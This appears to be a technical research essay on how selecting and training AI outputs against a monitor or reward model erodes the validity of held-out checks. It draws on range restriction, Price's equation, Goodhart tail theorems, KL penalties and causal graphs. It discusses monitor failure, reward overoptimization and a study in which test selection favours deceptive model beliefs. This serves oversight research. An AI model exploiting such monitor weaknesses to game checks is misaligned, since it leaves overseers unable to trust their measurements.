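The loss from shared errors is an instance of Berkson's paradox, which Joseph Berkson described in 1946 using hospital patients. Suppose diabetes and gallbladder inflammation are unrelated in the general public. A hospital patient without diabetes must have been admitted for some other reason, which may be gallbladder inflammation. In a study of hospital patients, the two diseases therefore appear to protect against each other. Hospital admission is a collider, a variable with two or more causes, and selecting on a collider creates an association between its causes.

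A monitor's verdict can be a collider too. Suppose that half of 1,000 solutions are correct and half are tidy, with no correlation between the two, and that a monitor passes any solution that is correct or tidy. Of the 750 that pass, all 250 untidy solutions are correct, because an untidy solution can pass only by being correct, but only 250 of the 500 tidy ones are. The correlation between tidiness and correctness is therefore −0.5 among the solutions that pass, although it is 0 among all 1,000.

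Selection still raises the share of correct solutions from 50% to 67%, but it can make later checks less reliable. A held-out reviewer who also gives credit for tidiness now prefers the tidy solutions, half of which are wrong, to the untidy ones, which are all correct.

The same thing happens in the table's example of shared errors. Before selection, H's errors are unrelated to quality. After selection on S, they correlate with quality at about −0.28, because mediocre solutions needed a favourable error to survive, while excellent ones could survive without one. This negative correlation lowers the validity of H from 0.50, its value with independent errors, to 0.33.

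Any imperfect score is the sum of the truth and an error, so selecting on it can make the two negatively correlated. Hunter and colleagues work through a case in which true scores and errors are unrelated among applicants but correlate −0.47 among the people selected. Sackett and colleagues got the same figure by simulating two unrelated tests, adding the scores together and keeping the top half. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, with the truth and the error in place of the two tests.

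Sums deserve particular attention because a training reward is often a sum. Under the coding agent's reward, a solution that the monitor dislikes can make up for it by passing more tests. Sackett and colleagues simulated several kinds of selection on two tests that correlated 0.50 among applicants, always keeping half of the applicants:

| Rule for selecting applicants | Correlation between tests A and B among those selected |
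|---|---|
| No selection | 0.50 |
| A pass mark on A, then a pass mark on B | 0.35 |
| A cut on A alone | 0.33 |
| A cut on 10A + B | 0.25 |
| A cut on 3A + B | 0.13 |
| A cut on A + B | 0.05 |

Selecting on the sum of two scores distorts the correlation between them much more than setting a separate pass mark for each, because in a sum a high score on one can make up for a low score on the other. The distortion is greatest when the two scores have equal weight. If the reward adds the number of tests passed to the monitor's approval, and a developer keeps only the highest-reward solutions, the two scores may look unrelated or even opposed, even if they agreed quite well among all the solutions.

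Sackett and colleagues found this in real admissions data. They studied 1,787 medical and dental students in Belgium who had been admitted after an entrance examination that about 30% of candidates passed. The examination score was the sum of several tests, including one of science knowledge and one of cognitive ability. Among the admitted students, these two tests correlated only 0.13, which is surprisingly low for such tests. Correcting for selection raised the correlation to 0.46. The same correction changed the cognitive test's correlation with later grades from −0.07 to 0.16. Without it, students with higher cognitive scores would have seemed to get slightly lower grades.

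The effect is smaller across the wider literature. Sackett and colleagues also reviewed earlier studies of how interview ratings correlate with ability tests. The average correlation was 0.19 where employers had not selected on both measures and 0.13 where they had, or might have. The difference is in the predicted direction, but the studies also varied in other ways.

Selecting on the sum of two scores can narrow the range of each and also let a high score on one compensate for a low score on the other. Zimmermann and colleagues simulated 1,000 applicants to a medical school that admits the top 20% on the sum of an entrance test and school grades. Test scores and grades were almost uncorrelated among applicants (0.01) but strongly negatively correlated among those admitted (−0.71). The test's correlation with later success fell from 0.57 among applicants to 0.37 among those admitted. Removing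 the influence of grades on the test scores raised it only to 0.40, so the researchers attributed most of the drop to the narrower range.

### When selection makes a check look better

A check's validity rises in two rows of the earlier table, and a simple rule separates such cases from the rest. When selection is weak, k is small, and the formula for indirect restriction is approximately

r′ ≈ r + k × [r(a² + b²)/2 − ab]

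The first term in the bracket comes from the shrinking spread of G and H, which raises the correlation, and the second from their shrinking covariance, which lowers it. Validity rises if the bracket is positive, that is, if

r > 2ab / (a² + b²)

The threshold on the right-hand side depends only on the ratio of a to b. If S correlates equally with G and H, the threshold is 1, so validity can't rise. The threshold is 0.8 if one correlation is twice the other, 0.6 if it is three times the other, and 0.2 if it is ten times the other.

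For selection on S to raise the validity of a check that starts at 0.6, S has to correlate more than three times as strongly with one of G and H as with the other. This is demanding, because independent errors would make b equal to 0.6a, and b has to be below about 0.33a or above about 3a. S and H have to measure largely different parts of the goal, not just make different mistakes, or else S has to be mostly about something that affects H and not G. Even in these fairly unusual cases, the gain can be small. For example, if a is 0.6 and b is 0.15, keeping the top 10% raises the validity of H from 0.60 to 0.63.

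Strict selection relaxes the condition on b slightly. When a and r are both 0.6, weak selection helps the check only if b is below 0.20, while keeping the top 10% helps if b is below about 0.22.

As Sackett and colleagues point out, the correlation can change sign only if ab is greater than r, because only then can selection remove more covariance than there was to begin with. Two fairly good scores that agree with each other mainly for bad reasons could meet this condition. If a and b are 0.7 and r is 0.3, keeping the top 10% would lower the validity of the check from 0.30 to about −0.18.

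These effects reverse if selection increases the spread of S, because u is then above 1 and k is negative. *Indirect Selection*, a chapter of an online textbook by Matthew Jané, illustrates this with two variables that correlate 0.50 with each other and each correlate 0.80 with a third. Dropping everyone more than half a standard deviation below the mean on the third variable lowers the correlation between the first two to 0.25. Keeping only people more than one standard deviation from that mean, in either direction, raises it to 0.74.

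An AI developer could easily do the latter by accident. Suppose the developer wants to validate a new check and assembles a set of solutions that the existing monitor considers clearly clean or clearly suspicious, leaving out the doubtful ones. If the set includes only solutions more than one standard deviation from the monitor's average, k is about −1.5, and the checks from the earlier table come out as follows:

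| What S and H have in common | Among all solutions | Among clear passes and clear failures on S | Among the top 10% on S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the goal | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| The goal and some errors | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Only a nuisance | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The ranking of the four checks on the validation set reverses on the solutions that pass the monitor. The check that shares the monitor's errors ranks first on the validation set and last on those solutions. A developer who chose a held-out check by its performance on such a validation set would therefore tend to choose one that duplicates the monitor.

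The spread can even grow when a developer discards the lowest scores, but only if the distribution is lopsided. *The occurrence of an increase in correlation with explicit selection* (McGuire, 1986) demonstrated this with a small dataset in which a test was more valid among the people selected than among all applicants. Suppose that of 100 attempts at a hard problem with ten tests, 90 pass no tests, five pass one and five pass all ten. The standard deviation of the number passed is 2.2. If the developer discards the attempts that passed nothing, it rises to 4.5, because most of the scores were clustered at zero. Scores on difficult coding tasks could well look like this, so a developer should measure u and not assume that it is below 1.

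### How far to trust the formulas

Employers use these formulas in reverse, to estimate from the people they hired how well a test would have worked on everyone. This estimate depends heavily on knowing how people were selected. In the Belgian data, the correction for direct restriction raised the correlation between the science and cognitive tests from 0.13 to 0.16, while the correction that matched the schools' actual procedure raised it to 0.46. Hunter and colleagues estimated that using the wrong correction in the same way had led earlier reviews to understate the correlation between general mental ability and job performance by about 25%.

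Researchers can also correct too much. HumRRO's *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance* describes how Sackett later challenged fifty years of corrections in personnel research, arguing that they were systematically too large. With the corrections revised, structured interviews may predict job performance better than cognitive ability does. If specialists can disagree for decades about the size of a correction, an AI developer shouldn't put much weight on one calculated from guesses about how a population was selected.

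The corrections for selection also depend on statistical assumptions. Held and Foley (1994), in *Explanations for Accuracy of the General Multivariate Formulas*, note that Derrick Lawley had shown in the 1940s that scores needn't follow a bell curve, as long as the relations between them are straight lines with constant scatter. They tested the corrections by simulating selection at various levels of strictness on data from 147,288 applicants to the US Navy. When they selected on a composite whose scores bunched towards the top, the standard correction overestimated the true correlation, and the error grew as selection became stricter. When they selected on a composite with a nearly symmetrical distribution, the correction was about right unless selection was very strict. Novick and Thayer (1969), in *An Investigation of the Accuracy of the Pearson Selection Formulas*, had earlier concluded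 that the corrections were unsatisfactory even for moderate selection.

Monitor scores may cluster far more than aptitude scores do. In Zhou and Tao's training runs, the median suspicion score ended at zero. A score with most of its values at one end is unlikely to be linearly related to other variables, so for such scores the formulas indicate the direction of an effect more reliably than its size.

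Developers have a large advantage over employers, who can't observe the job performance of people they turned away. *A Comparison of Three Approaches* (Pfaffel, Schober and Spiel, 2016) therefore treats the employer's problem as one of missing data and tests ways of filling in the gaps. A developer who keeps the rejected solutions, or the weights of a rejected model, can examine them without deploying them, whereas the Air Corps had to let rejected candidates fly. Labelling a random sample from before selection would give r, a and b directly, with no correction needed.

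### Shifts in the average

Developers also compare averages. If the average score on a held-out check rises after selection, they would like to conclude that the models or outputs have improved. How much each average should move follows from an equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970 to describe evolution. For any trait z,

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

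Here w is the number of copies each member leaves in the next population, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the difference between a member's trait and that of its copies. The first term is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of changes between generations. The equation is true by definition and holds even when the relationships between variables are not linear.

When a developer discards some members and leaves the rest unchanged, w is 1 for those kept and 0 for those discarded, and the second term is zero. In MacDermott's example, the trait is alignment. Of all models, 10% are aligned, 18% pass the test, and 9% are aligned and pass. The covariance is 0.09 − 0.18 × 0.10 = 0.072. Dividing by 0.18 gives a rise of 0.40, so the aligned share goes from 10% to 50%, which agrees with the earlier result.

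The first term is easy to calculate when selection is on a continuous score and the relations are linear. Keeping the top 10% raises the average of S by 1.755 standard deviations, the average of G by a times that amount, and the average of H by b times that amount. The table compares the actual rise in H with the rise that the improvement in G alone would account for, which is r times the rise in G.

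| What S and H have in common | Rise in G | Rise in H | Rise in H that G accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the goal | 1.23 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| The goal and some errors | 1.23 | 1.23 | 0.74 |
| Nothing | 1.05 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Only a nuisance | 0 | 1.05 | 0 |

The average of H moves by the right amount only when the errors in S and H are independent. If S and H share errors, the average overstates the improvement by two thirds. If they measure different parts of the goal, the average doesn't move despite a real improvement.

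If S and H have only a nuisance in common, selecting on S raises the average of H by a full standard deviation while quality stays the same. H's validity also goes up in this case. After selection on length, for example, human auditors would be better at picking the best of the surviving solutions, but comparing their average scores before and after selection would be useless for deciding whether the solutions had improved.

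Eicher (2026) applies this population approach to alignment testing. Each model in the study is a collection of beliefs, which affect both its responses to an alignment test and its value in real use. Selecting on the test can favour deceptive beliefs across the population, even if nobody trains any single model to deceive. In Price's terms, whether a belief spreads depends on its covariance with survival, and real-world value affects that covariance only to the extent that the test detects it.

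Animal and plant breeders use a simpler relation called the breeder's equation. The change in a trait's average from one generation to the next, called the response to selection, equals the trait's heritability times the selection differential. The selection differential is how far the chosen parents' average lies above the whole population's. If the offspring fully inherit this difference, their average equals that of the chosen parents. The differential is the product of the strictness of selection, the spread of the trait, and the correlation between the trait and the score used to choose the parents.

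Experiments in 2026 tested this arithmetic on two small open language models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B. They studied "value dynamics", or how a model's values change as it trains on selected answers. The researcher first fine-tuned the models either to prefer risky gambles or to tend to write insecure code. In each round, a model wrote six answers to every prompt, a judge kept the two it preferred, and the model trained on those. The researcher then measured the trait again on other prompts. For gambling, the measure was the share of answers that chose the risky option. For insecure code, it was a score for how the model described its own coding habits.

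The simplest prediction was that the trait would move to its average among the answers the judge had kept, as if it were fully heritable. Over 340 rounds, this prediction was off from the next measurement by an average of 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.128 for predicting no change. The rule was clearly useful, though the improvement for a single round was modest.

The selection differential was also predictable. The spread of the trait among the candidate answers, multiplied by the trait's correlation with the judge's preferences, accounted for 80% of the variation in the actual differentials over 367 rounds. The researcher left out the third factor, strictness, but this made little difference because strictness was constant and is about 0.95 for the best two of six draws from a bell curve.

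The long-range forecasts beat the assumption of no change by even more. Using only measurements from the first round, the researcher predicted the final value of the trait in each run with an average error of 0.118, compared with 0.431 for assuming no change. Most of the change came in the early rounds, and runs then tended to level off. In one run, the trait had stopped changing because the candidate answers had become too similar. Adding answers from the original model restored the spread, and the trait began to change again. In another run, the researcher replaced the judge with a rule that always preferred the least risky answer, and a trait that had climbed almost to the top of the scale came back down. Each intervention was tried only once, but both results were in the direction the breeder's equation predicts.

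The experiments used small models, short runs and two narrow traits, and each round only trained the model to imitate the selected answers. Reinforcement learning against a monitor might behave quite differently. The experiments also tracked averages, so they don't test the formula for how a held-out check's correlation changes.

Even so, the largest source of error in the forecasts was the assumption that the correlation between the judge's preferences and the trait would stay the same as in the first round. That correlation depended on which answers the judge had to choose between, and every round of selection and training changed those answers. In one set of runs that differed only in random seed, the correlation drifted enough to make the trait rise in some runs and fall in others.

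## What happens when selection becomes extreme

The formulas for range restriction assume a straight-line relationship, and that assumption is least safe at the far end of the distribution. A developer who keeps the best of ten thousand solutions relies on how the oversight signal (S) behaves at its highest values. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out what happens there for several kinds of error.

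They write the score as the goal plus an error:

S = G + X

They first assume that the error X is independent of the goal G. If ε is the standard deviation of X divided by that of G, the correlation between S and G is 1/√(1 + ε²). A correlation of 0.9 means that the error's standard deviation is a little less than half the goal's. They then keep only the top fraction α of cases by S and track the correlation between S and G among those cases as α shrinks towards zero. They usually track the average of G as well.

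### Three kinds of error

If G and X both follow bell curves, the correlation falls towards zero, but very slowly. For small α it is roughly

1 / (ε × √[2 ln(1/α) − ln ln(1/α²) − ln 2π])

and the square root of a logarithm hardly grows. The average of G keeps rising all the while.

In the second case, the goal G is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so it has a maximum. The error X follows an exponential distribution, so the chance of exceeding a given error falls by the same factor with each added unit. The correlation reaches zero at a finite threshold and stays there, and the average goal stops improving. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law, because pushing harder on the measure no longer improves the goal but doesn't harm it either.

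The third case keeps the bounded goal but gives the error a power-law tail, so the chance of an error above x falls only as a power of x, such as 1/x^2.5. The correlation becomes negative, and the average goal rises at first and then falls back towards its value before any selection, which is their strong Goodhart's law.

The table shows all three cases for scores that start with a correlation of 0.9. The average goal is given in standard deviations above the mean for the normal case and on the scale from 0 to 1 for the other two.

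| Share kept | Normal error: average G | Correlation | Exponential error: average G | Correlation | Power-law error: average G | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 10% | 1.58 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.90 | −0.25 |
| 1% | 2.40 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.78 | −0.18 |
| 0.1% | 3.03 | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.63 | −0.08 |
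| 0.01% | 3.56 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.56 | −0.03 |

These figures differ from the paper's constants for the bounded goal, which are based on a variance of 1. A goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12.

Correlation does not reliably indicate quality in the last two columns. At the top 10%, the power-law score is negatively correlated with the goal among the survivors, yet their average of 0.90 is the best that score achieves. The negative correlation means that the highest scorers in that group are worse than the rest, so stricter selection will lower the average.

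### Why the tails decide

If a developer keeps only solutions that score above some threshold t, a perfect solution (G = 1) needs an error above t − 1 to be kept, and a worthless one (G = 0) needs an error above t. How strongly the threshold favors the perfect solution depends on how much more often errors exceed t − 1 than t.

With normal errors, the perfect solution's advantage grows without limit as t rises, because each further unit of error reduces the probability by a larger factor. With the exponential errors in the table, the advantage is nearly 1,300 to 1 at every threshold above 1, so raising the threshold removes good and bad solutions in the same proportions and the average stays the same. With the power-law errors, the advantage is (t/(t − 1))^2.5, which is 5.7 at a threshold of 2, about 1.3 at a threshold of 11 and 1.03 at a threshold of 101. By then, selecting on S is almost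 the same as selecting at random with respect to the goal.

The correlation follows from how far the survivors overshoot the threshold. Exponential errors are "memoryless", meaning that the expected excess beyond a given error is the same however large that error is. Good and bad survivors therefore overshoot by the same amount on average, and their scores carry no information about quality. Under a power law, the expected excess grows in proportion to the error a solution needs to survive, and worthless solutions need larger errors. On average, at a threshold of 2, worthless survivors overshoot by 1.33 and perfect ones by 0.67, so the worst solutions get the highest scores.

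When the goal has no maximum, the tail of its distribution matters too. The essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains this case by considering the most likely way to reach a very high total. If G and X follow the same bell curve, a total of 8 standard deviations is about nine million times more likely to come from 4 and 4 than from 8 and 0. High scores therefore come from both G and X, and part of each increase in the score is an increase in G. Under power laws, one component makes up nearly all of a high total. If both densities fall with the fourth power, a total of 100 is about 400,000 times more likely to come from 99 and 1 than from 50 and 50.

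Under extreme selection, the outcome depends on whether the goal or the error has the heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if the goal's power-law tail is heavier than the error's, the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers approaches 1, so the score becomes a better guide to the goal as selection tightens. If the error's tail is heavier, that correlation turns negative.

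### A rule of thumb and where it fits

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that keeping a fraction smaller than ε = √(1/r² − 1) can be counterproductive, where r is the correlation between the score and the goal. By this rule, a score with a correlation of 0.9 shouldn't be used to keep less than about the top 48%. At 0.99 the limit is about 14%, and keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

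The rule applies when the goal is bounded and the error is exponential or power-law, and even then it gives only the order of magnitude. In the table, stricter selection stops helping at the top 14% with exponential error and at about the top 10% with power-law error, so the rule is three to five times too strict.

The rule is far off when errors are normally distributed. In their own analysis of that case, El-Mhamdi and Hoang place the problem at roughly α = exp(−1/(2ε²)), which is about one case in 50 billion for a score with a correlation of 0.99. The correlation among the selected cases would still be about 0.7 at that point. The rule also fails when the goal follows a power law. In one of their examples, following the rule would have meant stopping at one case in 256, but the strong effect appeared only at about one in four million.

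### Lost validity without lost quality

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. They also define the possible outcomes by what happens to the goal itself as the threshold on S rises:

| Form of Goodhart's law | Correlation of S with G among those kept | Average goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
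| Benign | Approaches zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Approaches its minimum |

By these definitions, the normal case is benign. Both cases with a bounded goal are weak because the goal returns to its average rather than its minimum. This includes the case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang had called strong.

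In the benign case, as with range restriction, the correlation can fall while quality rises. In the top 0.01% of the table's normal column, the correlation has dropped from 0.90 to 0.43, but the average solution is 3.56 standard deviations better than before selection. S has become worse at ranking the survivors, but it was still useful for selecting them. To distinguish this case from the weak form, a developer has to label some survivors at several levels of strictness and check whether their average quality keeps rising as selection gets stricter.

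Majka and El-Mhamdi show that dependence doesn't change this picture when goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error. The correlation still goes to zero and the goal still rises without limit. If a and b are the variances of G and X, and c is their covariance, the average goal above a high threshold m is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a = 1 and b = 0.25, this gives 0.8m when the two are independent, m when c is −0.25 and 0.71m when c is 0.25. With a fixed threshold, negative covariance gives the highest value, because a good solution has to overcome a negative error to reach the same score. But negative covariance also makes high scores rarer, so if the developer instead keeps a fixed share of solutions, the order reverses and positive covariance gives the best average.

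### Errors that depend on the goal

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out that if the error is independent of the goal, selection never does worse on average than choosing at random. It can do worse only if the error depends on the goal, as real errors often do. For example, an ambitious solution may be harder to evaluate than a routine one.

Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the goal is always positive and the error tends to be largest when the goal is close to zero. The highest scores therefore come from the worst cases, and the average goal among the cases selected falls towards its minimum. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. Suppose the threshold is 100 and the smallest possible error is 1. The average goal among cases that score above the threshold is about 1/10,000 if the chance of an error above x is 1/x², and about 1/100,000,000 if that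 chance is 1/x⁴.

This result depends on comparing the two tails at the same score. A threshold of 100 keeps one case in 10,000 under the heavier tail and one in 100 million under the lighter one. In this model, the average goal among the cases kept ends up roughly equal to the share kept, whatever the tail, so a developer who keeps a fixed share would eventually suffer the same harm in both cases. The example still shows that a lighter tail is no protection when errors favour bad cases.

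El-Mhamdi and Hoang go further with a case in which the average value of the goal falls without limit as selection becomes more extreme. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but a heavier tail where the goal is worse is enough to cause the fall.

Even without heavy tails, stricter selection on a score can achieve less of the goal than milder selection if the score's error depends on the goal's value. A footnote in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which the goal follows a standard normal distribution. The score is exact for cases more than one standard deviation from the mean, but for the rest it includes normal noise with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2. Keeping the top 37% by this score raises the average goal by 0.74 standard deviations. Keeping the top 0.5% raises it by only 0.36, because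 nearly all the cases kept are middling ones whose scores were raised by noise.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose developers underestimate how strongly past recommendations shape users' tastes. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the developers' measure correlated 0.8 with users' actual satisfaction. The setting that did best on the measure scored 986 for satisfaction, while the best available setting scored 56,539.

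### Penalties for moving too far

Developers who train a language model on a learned reward usually subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the starting model. They hope this keeps the model close to the outputs on which the reward is accurate. Kwa and his co-authors proved that the penalty can't guarantee this if the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of a very high reward falls more slowly than any exponential. For any target reward and any limit on KL divergence, however small, some model reaches the target within the limit.

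Making extremely high rewards slightly more common can raise the average reward a lot with little KL divergence. Suppose the chance of a reward above x is 1/x³. Raising the chance of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred increases the average reward by about 15, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. Raising the chance of a reward above a million to one in 100,000 also adds about 15, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003. If the rewards followed a bell curve with the same spread, the same increase would need a KL divergence of at least 150.

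In the version that incurs the smaller penalty, 99,999 outputs in 100,000 come from the model's old distribution. Unless true quality is also heavy-tailed, average quality can hardly have changed. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. But they also proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper bound, relaxing the penalty lets average quality rise without limit.

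The first theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think a fixed penalty is more likely to let both the reward and the KL divergence grow. They think failure is more likely when developers cap the divergence or adjust the penalty to hold it near a target, because the model then has to use a limited amount of divergence to increase either quality or error.

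They also examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The smaller model's rewards for 30,000 random token strings looked roughly normally distributed, as did the larger model's rewards for 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The distribution of the larger model's rewards for random strings was ambiguous. A direct search for high-reward strings found none that would make the theorem's strategy worthwhile. Producing the best string 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13, roughly the same divergence as choosing the best of 1.7 million samples.

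But light tails haven't prevented overoptimization in practice. Gao and colleagues observed it with learned reward models, and Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed, so they created heavy tails by raising the reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power (keeping its sign). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on this reward and scored the results with a stronger reward model held out of training. Under a KL penalty, the held-out score rose and then collapsed. When they instead used Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in the probability of particular outputs more heavily, the score rose and levelled off. This fits their proof that limiting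 Rényi divergence also limits how far the average reward can rise.

Raising a reward to a power doesn't change the order of the outputs, so best-of-n sampling would choose the same outputs with the original reward as with its tenth power. The shape of a reward's distribution therefore matters for training on average reward, but it is a poor guide to the results of selection, which depend only on how good the highest-ranked outputs are.

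### Finite selection and a second check

The limit theorems can be very inaccurate at realistic levels of selection. For a score that starts with a correlation of 0.9, the approximate formula for normal errors gives an impossible correlation of 1.85 at the top 10%. At the top one in a million, it gives 0.44, but the true value is 0.36. Choosing the best of a thousand outputs is roughly the table's 0.1% row, where normal error does little damage and power-law error removes most of the gain.

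Within a single system, the tail of the reward distribution can also vary in shape from prompt to prompt. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimated the upper tail separately for 500 prompts and found wide variation. Its "heavy" tails differ from those in the theorems, because its rewards have a maximum and a heavy tail means that many responses score close to it. Still, a developer who applied one limit on selection to every prompt would probably be too strict on some and too lax on others.

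Training runs can resemble the weak form long before selection reaches any limit. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, the training reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward and its correlation with the training reward both stayed near zero.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue from the tail theorems that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation. They are largely right about the breaking point, because the three scores in the first table start with identical correlations and only their tails determine what happens later. But the theorems don't make harm the default, as the benign case shows, and a developer who labels survivors as selection tightens can see the average goal level off. Even that may not settle where to stop, because El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculations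 for log-normal error suggest that the goal can rise, fall and then rise again to a new high, though they have doubts about the numerical accuracy.

These theorems all concern the score used for selection. A held-out check (H) can do much better. Suppose H also starts with a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, and its errors are independent of those in S. The next table gives H's correlation with the goal among solutions that survive selection on S.

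| Share kept by S | S has normal error | S has exponential error | S has power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| 1% | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.01% | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

H remains useful in every column, even where S is worthless. With power-law error, H regains all its validity because extreme selection on S is nearly random with respect to the goal, so the survivors again vary in quality as much as the original population. The developer could use H to find the good solutions among them.

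This depends on H being almost free of S's error. In the bottom row of the power-law column, every survivor has an error of at least 3.3, more than three times the range of the goal. If H included a tenth of that error, its correlation with the goal would be 0.90 before selection but only 0.39 among the survivors. A developer who validated H on unselected solutions would almost certainly miss this drop.

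## How the causes of a score decide what training on it does

The results so far concern selection, which keeps some outputs and discards others without changing any of them. Training, however, produces an agent that writes solutions the original agent would hardly ever have written. Whether a correlation measured on the original agent's work holds for these new solutions depends on why the two quantities were correlated.

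Suppose an untrained coding agent comments its code more fully when it has understood the problem, so its well-commented solutions are more often correct. A developer who selects those solutions will get more correct ones, but training the agent to write longer comments will produce longer comments and perhaps nothing else. Statisticians call the selecting "conditioning" and the training "intervening". In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, P(G | S = s) is the quality of solutions that happen to score s, and P(G | do(S = s)) is the quality of solutions after someone has forced the score to s.

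### One rise in the score, three explanations

A simple causal graph for oversight has four variables. Quality, the goal (G), affects both the oversight signal (S) and the held-out check (H). A nuisance (N), such as length, tone or confident wording, also affects S and may affect H. Neither S nor N affects G, so raising S directly or through N leaves quality unchanged.

A linear version of the graph is

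S = G + N

H = G + 0.5N + E

where E is the check's own random error. Let G, N and E be independent, with variances of 1, 1 and 0.5. At the start, S correlates 0.71 with the goal and H correlates 0.76.

Keeping the top 10% of outputs by S raises the average of S by 2.48. Training could raise it by the same amount, and the table shows what else would change.

| How the average of S rises by 2.48 | Rise in G | Rise in N | Rise in H |
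|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the top 10% by S | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.86 |
| Training that moves only G | 2.48 | 0 | 2.48 |
| Training that moves only N | 0 | 2.48 | 1.24 |

The original distribution determines how a rise in S divides between G and N under selection, but nothing in the original data determines this under training, and S looks the same however the rise divides. The check H is more informative, because a developer who knew the coefficients in the two equations could calculate the rise in G by doubling the rise in H and subtracting the rise in S. But a developer who relied on the old correlation between H and G would infer from a rise of 1.24 in H that G had risen by about 0.7, even if training had changed only N.

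Taken literally, intervening on S would mean overwriting the number, which would change nothing else in the graph. Training instead changes S through its causes, by adjusting the model's weights and therefore its outputs. So in practice, we need to know which of those causes the training changes.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies this diagnosis to reward models that learn from human ratings. These models learn the association between ratings and features such as response length, bullet points and a confident tone. The association is real in the rated data, but it doesn't show whether making answers longer would actually satisfy people more, and a model trained on the reward acts as though it would.

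### Three things that training can change

Training can change how H relates to G in three ways. It can change the distribution of G, the distribution of N, or the way H responds to G. Selection can change only the distributions, because it alters neither the outputs nor the process that scores them.

The last column of the table shows a check that N doesn't enter at all, H = G + E.

| What training does | Correlation of S with G | Correlation of H with G | The same, if N doesn't enter H |
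|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Makes nearly all outputs good (variance of G falls to 0.25) | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Removes variation in N | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Spreads N (variance rises to 4) | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Weakens H's response to G (coefficient falls from 1 to 0.3) | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

As in the earlier base-rate example, the best outcome in the table, where nearly every output is good, gives H its second-lowest correlation with G. S is even less helpful, because its correlation with G is 0.45 both when training has made nearly every output good and when it has only spread the nuisance.

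In the bottom row, training has changed the link between quality and the check. Training may change how the model represents the thing a probe looks for, for instance. The probe's score and the goal can then each vary as much as before but be only weakly correlated. Training can also strengthen the link. If it made the agent's work easier to read, so that H's coefficient on G rose from 1 to 1.5, the correlation would rise from 0.76 to 0.87.

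The average of N and its spread have different effects. If training makes every solution equally and extremely confident, the average of H rises without the solutions being any better, but N no longer varies, so H ranks the solutions better than before. The ranking gets worse when training raises N in some outputs and not in others, and it gets worst when confidence rises in the worst solutions. When N has a variance of 4 and a correlation of −0.5 with G, the correlation of H with G is 0.41, compared with 0.63 when N and G are independent.

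This complicates the earlier advice to compare the slope of H on G before and after training. Selecting the top 10% of outputs by S makes N and G correlate at −0.71 among the selected outputs, and the slope of H on G falls from 1 to 0.64 even though H's response to G has not changed. A developer who has labels for G and can also measure N should therefore fit H to both. If the two coefficients are unchanged, training has only altered the mix of outputs. If the coefficient on G has fallen, the check itself no longer works as it did, and correcting for selection will not repair it. Measuring N is easy when N is length, but impossible when it is a nuisance nobody has thought of.

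### The cheapest cause to move

Price's equation gives a rough idea of which cause will rise more. If training favours outputs with high S, each trait at first rises in proportion to its covariance with S among the outputs the model currently produces. When S = G + N and the two causes are independent, each cause's covariance with S equals its own variance, so the cause that varies more across samples contributes more to the initial rise in S.

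Many training methods compare several answers to the same problem, so the variance that matters is the variance within a problem, which may be much smaller than the variance across all outputs. An agent can usually solve an easy problem and usually can't solve a very hard one, so its answers to any single problem may differ little in correctness and a lot in wording. Suppose that, within one problem, G has a variance of 0.1 and N a variance of 0.9. Then nine-tenths of the early rise in S comes from wording. S might still correlate 0.71 with quality across all problems, but within a problem the correlation is only 0.32. A developer who validated S on a mixed set of problems would have measured the higher correlation, although the lower one is what matters for these training methods.

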